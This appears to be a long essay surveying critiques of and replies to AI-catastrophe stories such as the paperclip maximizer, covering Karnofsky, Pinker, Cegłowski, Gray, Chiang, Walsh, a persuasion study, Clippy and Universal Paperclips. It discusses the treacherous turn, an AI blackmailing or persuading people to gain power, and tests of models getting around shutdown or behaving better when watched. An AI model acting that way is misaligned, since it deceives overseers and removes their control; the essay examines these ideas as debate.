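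Karnofsky's first objection was that the institute's plan was itself extremely dangerous. He thought that switching on a superintelligence designed by the institute would end in disaster more than 90% of the time, even if the institute believed its utility function was safe and 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof. Complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first, and cryptographers still find mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice.

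Karnofsky then accused the institute of ignoring the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool because it displays the best route and lets the driver decide whether to take it, whereas an agent would work out the route and then drive. He argued that nearly all software worked like Google Maps, that a very intelligent tool would be far safer than an agent, and that such a tool could help people solve the remaining problems. He noted that Omohundro's paper on AI drives defined an AI as a system with goals, and so assumed that an AI would be an agent, which was the point in dispute.

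His last main objection was that the institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen. Weaker AIs might transform the world and make the theory irrelevant long before anything like a superintelligence arrived. He also complained that the institute had few impressive supporters, that its staff seemed to think themselves unusually rational despite having accomplished little, and that a thief had taken $118,803 from it in 2009, when its budget was $541,080.

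The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct or had answers that the institute had never written down clearly. Its founder had been writing on the subject for more than a decade, but the institute had circulated memorable examples much faster than careful arguments.

Karnofsky did not mention paperclips in any of his three main objections, and he already believed that AI was dangerous. He was put off by the theory behind the stories, especially its assumption that an AI would be a single agent with a written utility function, and by the people promoting it. His tool objection has held up only partly. For some years language models behaved much like the map in his example, answering questions and leaving the rest to people. Companies then gave them the means to act, because customers will pay more for an assistant that carries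 out tasks. Karnofsky had considered the reply that people would build agents in a race for power, and answered that anyone that reckless would also ignore safety theory.

He kept talking to the institute. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he asked whether MIRI was engaging the most important community. Two young researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, attended to raise their own objections. Less than three years later, both co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an attempt to engage the people MIRI had not reached.

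By then Karnofsky had changed his mind. His biggest question had always been why so few people with relevant expertise were worried, and he had assumed that the experts had good reasons they hadn't bothered to explain. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he says he gave up this assumption as he got to know AI researchers, saw how people received *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from the Puerto Rico conference. He concluded that the experts had no unstated rebuttal, because no academic field was really responsible for the question.

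The book therefore influenced him largely through other people's reactions to it. He had read the argument years earlier and found it unconvincing. He now paid more attention to simple arguments that reach surprising conclusions, have no clear flaw and tend to make people recoil. The paperclip argument fits this description. He also became less insistent on ideas that people can test and adjust as they go, a change that Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* discusses at greater length.

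Karnofsky's change of mind probably did more for the field than any number of blog readers. Open Philanthropy became one of the field's largest funders, and in 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Yet he never fully adopted the old picture. In his Cold Takes essay, AIs no smarter than people win because there are so many of them.

### What machine-learning researchers liked

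Vael Gates and Collin Burns wanted to know what would persuade ordinary machine-learning researchers. In December 2022 they reported a small pilot study in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They chose authors at random from three leading machine-learning conferences, and about 28 of them read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. Participants rated each introduction on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

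The researchers preferred Steinhardt's "More is Different for AI", a series of blog posts about how larger AI systems behave in unexpected ways. Next came a talk by Gates and an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman, followed by pieces by John Schulman of OpenAI and by Stuart Russell. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith came last, in that order. Gates and Burns remarked that effective altruists tended to like those three very much. In their comments, the researchers asked to hear from people who worked in AI, wanted evidence instead of speculation, and disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear.

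None of the eight texts was by Bostrom or Yudkowsky, so although this result seems to show that stories of catastrophe put technical people off, the study didn't test the famous versions. It did include similar stories. Russell's piece, which compares a badly specified objective to the wishes of King Midas, ranked in the middle, and Cotra's, which describes an AI that behaves well only until it has enough power, ranked near the bottom. But one post in Steinhardt's series, which the readers liked best, also works through the case of a model that behaves as intended during training so that it can pursue another goal afterwards. This is the treacherous turn in the language of machine learning, written by someone the readers regarded as a colleague.

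So the idea itself probably didn't put them off. The study can't show what did, because the texts differed in many ways at once. Carlsmith's talk was more philosophical than Steinhardt's posts and more direct about human extinction, and Carlsmith was not a machine-learning researcher. One reader of the study noticed that several of the better-liked texts contained less about extinction, and worried that those texts might inspire people to work on something else.

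The ranking is also uncertain. Steinhardt's text averaged 5.7 out of 7 for how much readers liked it and Gates's talk averaged 5.4, a gap that could easily be chance with so few readers. Everyone read the eight texts in the same order, so the early ones could have affected how readers rated the later ones. Tiredness can't fully explain the ranking, since Gates's talk came seventh and still did well. But the researchers who read the texts could see who had written each one, and Gates was running the study.

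Another reader objected that Gates and Burns had asked which presentation worked best, as if the argument were sound and only needed to be presented better. Some of the researchers already knew the basic case and didn't accept it, and the reader thought it would be more useful to find out why. Gates replied that about 100 AI researchers had been asked that in a separate set of interviews.

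## Ridicule and the replies to it

Many people who heard these stories just laughed. Most of their jokes contain an argument that deserves a reply. Some of the arguments are that a machine couldn't be that stupid or that powerful, while others are about the people who tell the stories and what they gain from telling them.

### Too clever to be so stupid

The psychologist Steven Pinker made fun of the paperclip story in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Popular Science published an adaptation of the passage as *We're told to fear robots*. Pinker describes an AI that floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam, and another that turns the reachable universe into paperclips. He says he isn't making these up. He thinks such scenarios refute themselves, because they require people who are brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI but "so moronic that they would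 give it control of the universe" without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but can't understand a simple request. He compares such an AI to the robot in the television comedy *Get Smart* that hears "Kill the light" and pulls out a pistol.

The usual reply to this last point is that an AI could know what people want without wanting it too, just as people know why evolution gave them a sex drive and still use contraception. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book added that very few men donate to sperm banks as often as they can.

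Pinker could answer that an AI with only one goal isn't really intelligent. He writes that intelligence is the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes a sharper version, in which he calls a machine that cares only about paperclips "artificially stupid". But balancing goals is a skill only for someone who has several. A chess program, for example, doesn't play worse because it ignores its opponent's feelings.

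Earlier in the same passage, Pinker says that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", which is very close to the orthogonality thesis. He uses it to argue that a clever machine needn't want to dominate anyone, just as jets that fly better than eagles won't swoop down and seize cattle. But the same premise supports the opposing case, because if goals are separate from intelligence, an AI that wants only paperclips needn't be stupid.

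He is right that a clever machine needn't have an urge to dominate. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* similarly argues that AI never developed a survival instinct because it never had to evolve. In another Scientific American article, Michael Shermer suggests that a computer would need emotions to want to make paperclips. These are good objections to films about resentful robots, but they don't answer the argument from instrumental convergence. That argument doesn't depend on emotions or urges, just as a chess program doesn't need them to protect its queen.

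Pinker's point about testing is stronger, since a factory owner would be a fool to give an untested machine control of everything. But in the treacherous turn, people do test their AI thoroughly. Pinker also wrote that he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, although OpenAI and DeepMind had both publicly made it their goal. If anyone did imagine a malevolent and tamper-proof computer, Pinker's solution was simple: "Don't build one." Yudkowsky and Soares give the same advice in their book but don't trust people to follow it.

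The joke about the robot that shoots the light therefore applies only to the instructed-goal reading, and only when the storyteller makes the AI misunderstand its orders. On the learned-goal reading, nobody gives the AI an order it could misunderstand. Pinker's only argument against the arbitrary-goal reading is his definition of intelligence.

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, doubted that a brilliant mind would have such a simple goal for another reason, which was that complex minds probably have complex motivations. In *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a talk he gave in Zagreb in October 2016, he said he thought that a paperclip maximizer would spend its time writing poems about paperclips or arguing about them on Reddit. He added that his cleverest roommate had done nothing but lie around smoking and playing *World of Warcraft*.

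Matthew Gray answered him for MIRI in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). Gray argued that an agent choosing between writing poetry and building a factory will build the factory if it compares the plans by how many paperclips it expects from each. This is true, but only of agents that compare plans that way. Developers don't give language models a paperclip count to maximize, and Cegłowski's distractible poet in some ways describes them better than Gray's agent does. Gray's other reply, that a mind with complicated or changing goals won't necessarily have humane ones, has held up better.

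### Hawking's cat and planning permission

Cegłowski also doubted that intelligence would give an AI much power. He said that Stephen Hawking, one of the cleverest people alive, couldn't talk his cat into its carrier if it didn't want to go. An AI on a server would have no body, and so couldn't force it in either. Even a strong and healthy Einstein would have had to use force, and the cat would have resisted fairly well. His other example was the Australian soldiers who set out in the 1930s to kill large numbers of emus with machine guns and lost because the birds scattered.

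Gray replied that an internet connection is enough. Software can already trade shares, send emails and rent computers, and an AI that needed a cat in a carrier could hire someone to put it there. He thought people would also be much easier to control than cats, because an AI could talk to them and so persuade, pay or blackmail them. As for the emus, he argued that repeated encounters favour the cleverer side. People once fought rats with clubs and now use traps, poison and birth control. The emus' victory didn't last, since the Australian government later paid hunters for tens of thousands of dead emus.

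The attack on Hugging Face supports Gray on the narrow point, because agents with no bodies did real damage to a company unconnected to their test. It isn't evidence that they could have defeated everyone who tried to stop them. Cegłowski makes a better argument about this using *Gilligan's Island*, the television comedy about castaways, in which the Professor is a genius but can't build a boat. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on an island, Cegłowski said, they would need centuries to make a microchip. Gray answered that a rack of servers could hold villages of Einsteins who share every discovery at once. But a village of Einsteins on the island would still have no chip factory. Pinker quotes Ramez Naam making much the same point about an AI that designs a faster processor and then has to manufacture it.

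In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* (September 2026), Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, makes a legal version of the joke. He says the paperclip story "confuses intelligence with power" and argues that turning the planet into paperclip factories would require planning permission. Even with permission, the builders would face a public outcry, lawsuits, and activists in front of the bulldozers. He thinks data centres are the nearest thing to paperclips today, and people are increasingly objecting to those.

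An AI that could defeat every army could ignore planning rules, because they depend on courts and police to enforce them. But after Walsh's joke, the storyteller still has to explain how the AI gets that far. Without nanotechnology it needs ordinary factories, and people can see them being built and object. Companies have built many data centres despite such opposition, because other people wanted what the computers could do, and people could apply for permits on behalf of a useful AI for the same reason.

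Walsh still takes some dangers seriously. He ranks the paperclip maximizer as the second least probable of five scenarios, less likely than engineered viruses or nuclear war. He thinks the most probable is that people will wreck their own society with AI's help, through lost jobs, misinformation and artificial companions.

Some critics exaggerate the power of the AI in the story. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote that Bostrom expected a superintelligence to achieve "virtual omnipotence". MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that Bostrom never says this. An AI only has to be stronger than its opponents, so showing that nothing can be omnipotent doesn't rule out a takeover.

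François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, complained in 2017 that believers in an intelligence explosion treated intelligence as a superpower with almost supernatural effects. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) calls this "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee". The comparison supports the idea that intelligence eventually brings power, but not that it does so within days. People do decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests, but they got that power over thousands of generations, by passing on tools and knowledge. One clever person alone in the forest with no tools would have reason to fear the chimpanzees.

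This kind of ridicule applies to all three readings of the paperclip story, whether the AI's goal came from an order, from training or from no particular source, because in each reading people die only if the AI is strong enough to beat them.

Another of Cegłowski's jokes weakens his own case. He said that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of writing a perfect moral code for a machine that keeps rewriting itself. Gray agreed and said that this was a good reason not to try. If Cegłowski is right about human engineering, a powerful AI would be more dangerous, and people would have to rely on his argument about the cat, that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee control.

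### Companies as paperclip maximizers

In December 2017 two science fiction writers said that companies are paperclip maximizers that already exist. Ted Chiang's essay for BuzzFeed News, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017), began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilization to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought the AI did what every technology start-up wishes it could do, which is to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors.

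Chiang had once found it odd that these imaginary AIs could solve any problem but lacked insight, by which he means the ability to step back and ask whether a plan is a good idea. Then he realised that companies lack it too. The people who run a company may have insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. He concluded that Silicon Valley had imagined "a devil in their own image".

Chiang believed the fears were sincere. If the warnings were a trick to draw attention away from Facebook, he reasoned, Mark Zuckerberg would be giving the loudest ones, and Zuckerberg didn't seem worried about AI at all. But Chiang thought the fears came from people who couldn't see moderation as a virtue.

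Charles Stross made the same comparison that month at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, calling companies "slow AIs" in *Dude, you broke the Future!* According to Boing Boing (2017), he thought that technology billionaires were projecting onto computers their fear of the businesses they nominally control. O'Reilly's *Maximizing paper clips* picked up the comparison and applied it to financial software, which does the most harm when it works properly and maximizes short-term returns to shareholders. The comparison is still popular, and Mishra (2025) uses it in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* to discuss AI and education.

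Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He liked the analogy but didn't think it was evidence against anything. A fusion power plant would resemble a star in many ways, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. He also compared Chiang's argument to saying that global warming isn't real because Hollywood celebrities worry about it and Hollywood has problems of its own. He added that the theory came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley took it up later. The billionaires did take it up later, but the earliest audience on the mailing lists included many programmers.

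Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing mainly about capitalism. One noted that Stross used companies as a guide to how an artificial agent might behave, not as a reason to dismiss AI risk. Another argued that worries about AI and capitalism belong together, since the organizations most likely to build a dangerous AI are companies that put making money above almost everything else.

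The comparison supports the paperclip story against Pinker. Alexander points out that Facebook has thousands of employees who know that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. So an organization can be clever, understand people well and still pursue something else. Gray similarly used a company as an example of a complex system with the simple goal of maximizing its value.

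Companies are also a less frightening example because they need living customers and consist of people, who can resign, go to the newspapers or refuse an order. An AI might have none of these limits. Chiang's strawberry AI gets its goal from whoever put it to work, so his satire fits the instructed-goal reading best. His explanation of why technologists find the danger plausible could apply to any of the readings, and it could be correct even if the danger is real.

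In *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, October 2026), the computer scientist Erik Larson wrote more generally about thought experiments. According to the article's opening summary, the paperclip maximizer reveals less about AI than about "our own intuitions and fears". Larson discusses Leibniz, who imagined walking around inside a thinking machine the size of a mill and finding only parts that push one another. He also mentions Einstein, who at sixteen wondered what the world would look like if he could run alongside a beam of light.

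Larson is partly right, because Bostrom first used the paperclips to challenge the intuition that a very intelligent mind must want something sensible, and a story can do that without providing any facts about machines. But a thought experiment that starts with an intuition can lead to something testable, as Einstein's daydream gradually led to relativity. The paperclip story has to be judged by the argument it leads to, and people's fears can't show whether that argument works.

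### Religion and recruitment

Cegłowski called the belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0". In his comparison, believers imagine building a God instead of believing in one. A good AI would offer them immortality, and a bad one would be their Devil. They also think the end is always near, and they need money. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* reports that Stross, too, thought the belief looked like a religion. The charge was still circulating in June 2026, when Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended Cegłowski's talk to new readers.

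Cegłowski had a careful reason for judging the idea by the people who hold it. If strangers in robes come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years, a sensible person suspects a cult, even if the strangers can answer every question. He calls this the outside view, and recommends it especially to people who know that clever arguments easily persuade them.

Gray accepted that an idea's strangeness is evidence against it, but said that the strangeness matters less once someone has examined the arguments. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. He added that religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and that medicine often does heal them.

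Cegłowski's own opening example supports Gray here. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The question sounded mad, but they answered it with calculations. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence, which is why Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" and said it couldn't be tested by experiment. In 2016 this was mostly fair. Researchers have since tested whether models get around a shutdown and whether they behave better when they think someone is watching, so parts of the subject can now be tested. Many AI safety researchers have also come to think the classic takeover scenario less likely, which isn't what one would expect of religious converts.

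A more recent complaint is that the stories help AI laboratories recruit. In September 2026 the Associated Press interviewed Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. In its report, which ABC News published as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), he says the arguments are unsound. He thinks they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking" and tempt the leading laboratories because they help "recruit certain types of folks".

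Guerrero-Saade knows the industry, and his suspicion is reasonable. People who believe that AI could decide humanity's fate have a strong reason to want a job building it, and a company gains prestige if the public thinks its product could end the world. But the stories are older than these companies, and they can also lead employees to quit. The same report mentions Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic because he thought that it and its competitors weren't acting responsibly. Guerrero-Saade's charge also applies equally to every reading of the paperclip story, since a company could recruit with any of them. The charge gives outsiders a good reason to check the laboratories' claims, but those claims might still be true.

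Cegłowski worried about a different effect on the industry, which he called "AI cosplay". Bostrom lists the skills an AI would need to take over the world, including strategy, hacking and social manipulation. Cegłowski thought some believers in Silicon Valley were using the list as a guide for themselves, and named Sam Altman as his favourite example. He compared them to nine-year-olds in a tent who cast shadows on the wall with a torch and then get scared of the monster.

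### Whether the stories distract from present harms

Cegłowski ended by warning that people who contemplate the infinite instead of fixing the drains will die of cholera. He meant that superintelligence was distracting the industry from surveillance and from the ways people use AI to exploit one another. Many others have said the same since. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes an editorial in *Nature* that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar says that Bostrom's book has wonderful stories that make the subject easy to talk about, but that the easiest risk to discuss isn't necessarily the greatest.

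Gray thought in 2017 that attention to one danger would probably draw attention to related ones. He gave no data, and neither did Cegłowski.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the question in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

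The frightening headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the critics are right, concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs should also have fallen. The table shows how the same headlines affected that concern. The adjusted *P* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, after a correction for the number of tests.

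| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI is capable of causing them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI is capable of causing them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| They are likely within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| They are likely within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
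| They would have a large impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| They would have a large impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results points towards distraction, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with more people. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, though they rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

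This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people stop caring about bias or jobs, but it doesn't cover everything critics mean by distraction. People can worry about two things at once, and the ratings allowed for that, but a grant-maker can spend each dollar only once and a legislature has limited time. The participants also read the headlines just once and answered soon afterwards. Cegłowski was complaining mainly about the people who run the industry, and nobody has done a similar experiment on them.

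### Jokes from the inside

People who took the stories seriously also made jokes about them. One LessWrong user posted for years as Clippy, a polite paperclip maximizer that shared its name with the talking paperclip in Microsoft Office. Clippy asked for help with Bitcoin, said that its creators were long gone, and accused people of bigotry for assuming that it would turn them into paperclips. It promised not to, but said it would be willing to if anyone asked.

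One user offered to make Clippy 10²⁰ kilograms of paperclips in fifty years for $50,000, and said that Clippy had already paid $1,000. That price works out to two trillion tonnes per dollar, and the whole order would use about 1/60,000 of the Earth's mass. Other users suspected that the Singularity Institute had invented Clippy for publicity, or that the man making the offer was Clippy himself, which he said he would stop denying.

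The joke gave people practice with the argument. They had to work out whether they could trade with an agent that valued nothing they valued. Somebody soon asked how they could know that Clippy wouldn't turn everyone into paperclips once it had enough power. That possibility is the treacherous turn, and they couldn't rule it out from Clippy's good manners. Even the man who made the deal thought paperclip maximizers were so ridiculous that hardly any could exist in the universe.

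Far more people came across the idea through *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game that the designer Frank Lantz released in October 2017. Know Your Meme's *Paperclip Maximizer* records that Kotaku, The Verge and Wired covered the game within weeks. The player acts as the AI, starting with little more than a button that makes one paperclip. The player sells the clips, buys wire, adjusts the price, and soon has machines that make them automatically. As production grows, people trust the AI more and allow it more processors and memory.

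The player can also earn trust by curing cancer or bringing about world peace. Most players do this gladly, because more trust means more paperclips. Eventually the player can spend that trust to release a fleet of hypnotic drones. The money and the customers then vanish from the screen, and players never learn what happened to the people. The player then converts the Earth and the rest of the universe, and at the end can take apart the AI's own machinery to make the last few clips.

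The game is a better reply to Pinker than most essays are. The player knows what human beings care about and has no grudge against them, but wipes them out anyway to raise the number at the top of the screen, so the disaster doesn't require any misunderstanding. The game also shows why an AI with a worthless goal might do a great deal of good first. But Lantz designed the world so that the player could win, and the drones work because he decided that they would, so the game doesn't help answer Walsh's question about whether intelligence is enough. It also relies on people's willingness to chase a number for an evening, and they can stop when they get bored.

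Believers have also used the joke against one another. In November 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that an employee of Anthropic, a company building the same kind of AI as OpenAI, had sent thousands of paperclips shaped like OpenAI's logo to OpenAI's office the year before. The implication was that OpenAI's approach to safety could lead to human extinction. Some retellings, such as the headline of Harikrishnan (2023), in *Rival Prank*, attribute the prank to Anthropic itself.

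### Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's book became a bestseller when it came out in September 2025. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, called it clear and compelling, and the actor Stephen Fry wanted every political leader to read it. The reviewer for *The Guardian* also found it clear, but thought its conclusions were hard to accept.

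Other reviewers were scathing. Stephen Marche, in *The New York Times*, compared following the authors' digressions to being locked in a room with annoying students who are trying mushrooms for the first time. Adam Becker's review in *The Atlantic* was titled "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", a harsher form of Guerrero-Saade's charge. The charge fits the authors poorly, since they want governments to stop the companies they are accused of helping.

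Pinker's old joke doesn't work against this book, because Sable's strange goals come from its training, not from a foolish order. The objection that intelligence is not power still applies, and so does the question of what people could do about the danger. In the discussion at Astral Codex Ten, one reader doubted that countries could ever agree to stop. The commenter who brought up the sperm banks replied that countries had already signed treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

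The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped to found effective altruism and takes the danger from AI seriously, was also disappointed. He had hoped the authors would update their case for modern machine learning and respond to criticism of their older arguments, but he thought they had done neither. Because he had known the argument for years and didn't find it funny, his complaint is harder to dismiss than Marche's.
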